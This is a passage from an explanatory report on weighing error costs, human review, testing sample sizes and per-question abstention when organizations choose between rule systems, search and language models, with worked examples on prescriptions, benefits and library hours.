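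Demir makes a similar comparison for legal citations, scoring each system by k × wrong citations + needless reviews. A k of 5 means one wrong citation is as bad as five needless reviews. In the test described earlier, accepting one model's answer only when a second agreed cut wrong citations by 9.0 percentage points and added 9.7 points of needless reviews, so the check is worthwhile once k exceeds about 1.1. At a k of 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of all items to a person. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research, and argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool, not the vendor, should choose how much risk to accept.

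### Adding a human reviewer

Many organizations respond to a high C by having someone check each answer before it goes out. If a check costs V and reviewers catch a share h of the wrong answers, the loss becomes

L = a × e × (1 − h) × s × C + a × V + (1 − a) × R

Suppose that, in the invented example, each check costs £1, including any correction, and reviewers catch 80% of wrong answers. RAG with review then has a loss of 0.0044C + 1.48, which makes it the cheapest option when C is between £50 and about £370. Below £50, the checks cost more than they save, and above about £370, the scripted system is cheaper.

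If reviewers catch only 30% of wrong answers, either RAG without review or the scripted system costs less than using reviewers at every value of C. The case for a human reviewer therefore depends on h, which few organizations measure.

There are good reasons to expect h to be low. When 5% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time, so a supervisor can't detect the problem from the approvals. NIST warns that people may assume AI works well in all settings and often see it as more objective than humans. Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they cite, yet courts have sanctioned some for false citations. Michigan's investigators failed to stop many wrong fraud findings.

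Better models may make reviewers less attentive. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, someone who checks 200 answers a day will see a wrong one about once a week, and may have stopped reading carefully by then.

The organization can estimate h by adding known wrong answers to the review queue. If reviewers catch 12 out of 40, h is 30%, give or take 14 percentage points. The planted errors should include true answers that omit an exception, since reviewers will have to catch those too. Software should remove any planted answer that a reviewer approves, so it never reaches the public.

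Reviewers also need enough time, the authority to reject an answer, and a source of information other than the one the system used. A clerk who checks a refund answer against the same outdated help page the system used will approve it. Five minutes of review for each high-severity answer may be better than 30 seconds for every answer, if the system can identify which ones are high-severity.

### What the average hides

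The formula measures every loss in money, which makes little sense for a death or a permanent injury. For harms like these, an organization should first set a limit on how often they may happen, then use the formula to choose among the systems that stay within that limit.

Even when every loss is financial, an organization should calculate the loss separately for each type of question, because an average can hide the worst losses. In the invented example, suppose 99% of the errors people act on cost £10 each and 1% cost £5,000. The average is £59.90, which is below the £74 break-even point, so the formula favors RAG. But over 100,000 questions, RAG would cause 22 losses of £5,000, compared with three for the scripted system. If nearly all the £5,000 losses come from one topic, such as appeal deadlines, the organization can send questions on that topic to the scripted system and use RAG for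 the rest.

Errors can also be concentrated among a few people, as they were in Robodebt. A system with an overall error rate of 5% could be wrong about 3% of the time for most users and every time for the 2% whose income varies from week to week. An organization should set a maximum error rate for each group it can identify, as well as an overall maximum.

Another problem is that the formula gives the same loss whether errors are independent or one error is repeated for every user. If 10,000 people each get one answer from a system, and each answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 100 people will get a wrong answer, and the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If there is instead a 1% chance that a shared rule is wrong for everybody, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

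A language model that gives the same wrong answer to a common question can cause errors for many people at once, and few organizations could afford to compensate 10,000 people at the same time. An organization can limit the damage by launching to a few hundred users, checking what happened to them, and expanding only if the results were right.

### How much testing is enough?

The earlier estimate that ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 300 error-free questions comes from a simple formula. If a system's true error rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the organization needs enough trials to reduce that chance to 5%, so n must be at least

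ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

A target error rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 trials. The table compares several targets with the safety integrity levels only to give a sense of scale, because those levels require much more than passing a test.

| Error rate must be below | Error-free trials needed | Safety integrity level with the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 |
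| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 |

If an expert takes two minutes to grade each answer, 2,995 trials take about 100 hours. One error during the test raises the number of trials needed to about 4,740. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the target rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error.

These trials support a claim about the average question. If the organization spreads 3,000 trials evenly over 100 topics, each topic gets 30, which is only enough to show that its error rate is below about 1 in 10. A topic where errors do severe harm needs its own large test.

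The trials also have to be independent. Running 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers, but if a model usually gives the same result each time, most of the repeats add little. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a test is worth with

number of answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per question and ρ measures how similar the results of repeated runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten runs and a ρ of 0.9, the 3,000 answers are worth only about 330 independent trials.

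Asking a model the same questions repeatedly can show whether its errors are consistent or random. Imagine one model that always gets the same two out of 100 questions wrong, and another that has a 2% chance of error on every question. If a tester asks each question once, both will probably make about two errors. If the tester asks each question 20 times, both will make about 40, but the first model's errors will all be on the same two questions, while the second's will be spread over many. The organization can give the first model scripted answers to those two questions. For the second, it could ask each question several times and use the most common answer.

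A rule system returns the same result every time, so its testers should spend the time on different cases instead.

### Limiting the risk on each question

Tests before launch can't reveal how risky a particular customer's question will be. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposed in February 2026 that software should estimate this while the customer waits:

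1. The model writes an answer to the question, and another program, the verifier, marks it as valid or invalid.
2. The software repeats this and calculates the share of invalid answers so far, with a margin of error.
3. If the share plus the margin is no more than the chosen limit, the software accepts the question and sends the customer the next answer the model writes.
4. If the share minus the margin is above the limit, the software abstains. It also abstains if it reaches a maximum number of answers without a result.

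For 95% confidence, the margin after n answers is

√( ln(2 × log₂(2n) ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n )

This margin is wider than the one for a test of fixed length because the software checks the result after every answer, and each check is another chance to stop on a lucky run.

The method is a sensible way to decide when to abstain, but it is far from practical for high-stakes questions. Mohandas tested it on Llama 3.3 70B, which is now old, with an allowed error rate of 40% and a maximum of 40 answers per question. The software accepted all the easy questions, half the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. With 40 answers the margin is still 26%, so even if every answer were valid, the software couldn't show that the error rate was below that.

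Showing that the error rate for a single question is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3.4 million answers, all of them valid. The number is this large because the margin used to calculate it has to hold for any error rate. An ordinary test requires only 2,995 answers because its calculation accounts for how rarely such errors occur.

Some of the reported results also don't match the formula. Accepting a question at the 40% limit requires at least 17 valid answers, but Mohandas reports an average of 9.3 for the easy questions. Rejecting one requires at least seven, but the average for the hard questions is 6.1.

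The guarantee also covers only the errors that the verifier detects. If the verifier accepts an outdated refund period, every answer that states that period will pass. If the verifier is reliable, the organization could use it to check each answer before the customer receives it, which the published method doesn't do.

Mohandas also describes a version that limits only errors above a chosen severity. An organization could then allow a few clumsy explanations but almost no wrong deadlines. Mohandas suggests enforcing safety-critical requirements with fixed checks, which seems much more promising than generating millions of answers.

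### Seven questions for choosing a system

An organization can work through these questions in order for each type of question or decision that it wants to automate:

1. What is the worst harm a wrong answer could do, who would suffer it, and can anyone undo it? If the harm is severe and irreversible, don't let a language model's answer take effect without an independent check.
2. Can people write the decision as conditions, using facts that the organization has or can confirm? If so, use rules, and leave any condition that requires judgment to a person.
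3. If not, does existing text answer most of the questions? If so, and if users can apply it to their own cases, use search.
4. Do users need help putting their problem into official terms or combining several documents? If so, consider a language model for that part of the work before letting it write whole answers.
5. Which of the remaining systems has the lowest expected loss, and does any group do much worse than the average?
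6. Can the organization run enough tests to support the error rate it needs? If not, reduce the system's scope or choose one that is easier to test.
7. Who answers the questions that the system declines, and who can switch it off? If there is nobody, don't launch it.

A hospital wants software to stop prescriptions that exceed a drug's maximum daily dose. An overdose can kill, and the limit is a number that software can compare with the prescription, so the first two questions lead to a rule. If a doctor orders 500 mg six times a day and the limit is 2,000 mg, the software calculates a total of 3,000 mg and blocks the order. If the limit depends on the patient's weight and the record doesn't include it, the software should ask for the weight.

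If the hospital also uses a language model to draft prescriptions from a doctor's notes, the rule should check every draft, and the model should not be able to change the limit. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers this kind of arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions protect equipment that AI controls.

The rule needs careful checking too. If someone enters a limit in milligrams that should be in micrograms, the software will allow 1,000 times the safe dose for every patient who takes that drug. Two pharmacists should enter each limit separately, and software should compare their entries. Testers can then try doses just below, at and just above each limit, which takes only 4,500 tests for 1,500 drugs. The hospital should also track how often doctors override the warnings, because people who see many needless warnings tend to dismiss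 them all. A dose that passes may still be wrong for the patient, so a pharmacist should also review it.

In decisions about benefit eligibility, a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for rent, and paying the benefit later won't reverse an eviction. A wrong approval can also do harm if the agency demands the money back a year later. Most conditions, such as age, residence and income, suit a rule system, but others, such as whether someone had a reasonable excuse, require a person's judgment.

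A language model could extract facts from claimants' descriptions for them to confirm, as in the hybrid designs described earlier. Software could approve clear cases if the law allows, but a person with the time and authority to disagree should decide every proposed refusal. The agency should test those reviewers by planting known errors, and check results separately for groups such as students and people with irregular earnings.

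The agency should assess the task of answering general questions about benefits separately. For someone who needs a form, a search that shows the page on how to apply may be enough. The agency should direct anyone who asks whether they qualify to the eligibility system, because a general answer could lead them not to claim.

A wrong answer about a library's opening hours usually causes a wasted trip, which might cost someone £8 in time and bus fares. With that figure, the formula gives a loss of about £2.02 per question for the scripted system in the invented example and £0.78 for RAG. But the library already has its hours in a table, so software can look them up by branch and date. If this lookup answers 98% of questions with a 1% error rate, the loss is about £0.14 per question.

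Because the severity is low, the library could safely use a language model, but it doesn't need one to display a table. A model might be worth adding for questions such as "Can I drop my books off after work on the bank holiday?" It should take the hours from the same table, and about 300 varied questions would be plenty to test it. But if nobody enters the Christmas closure in that table, both systems will give people the wrong hours.
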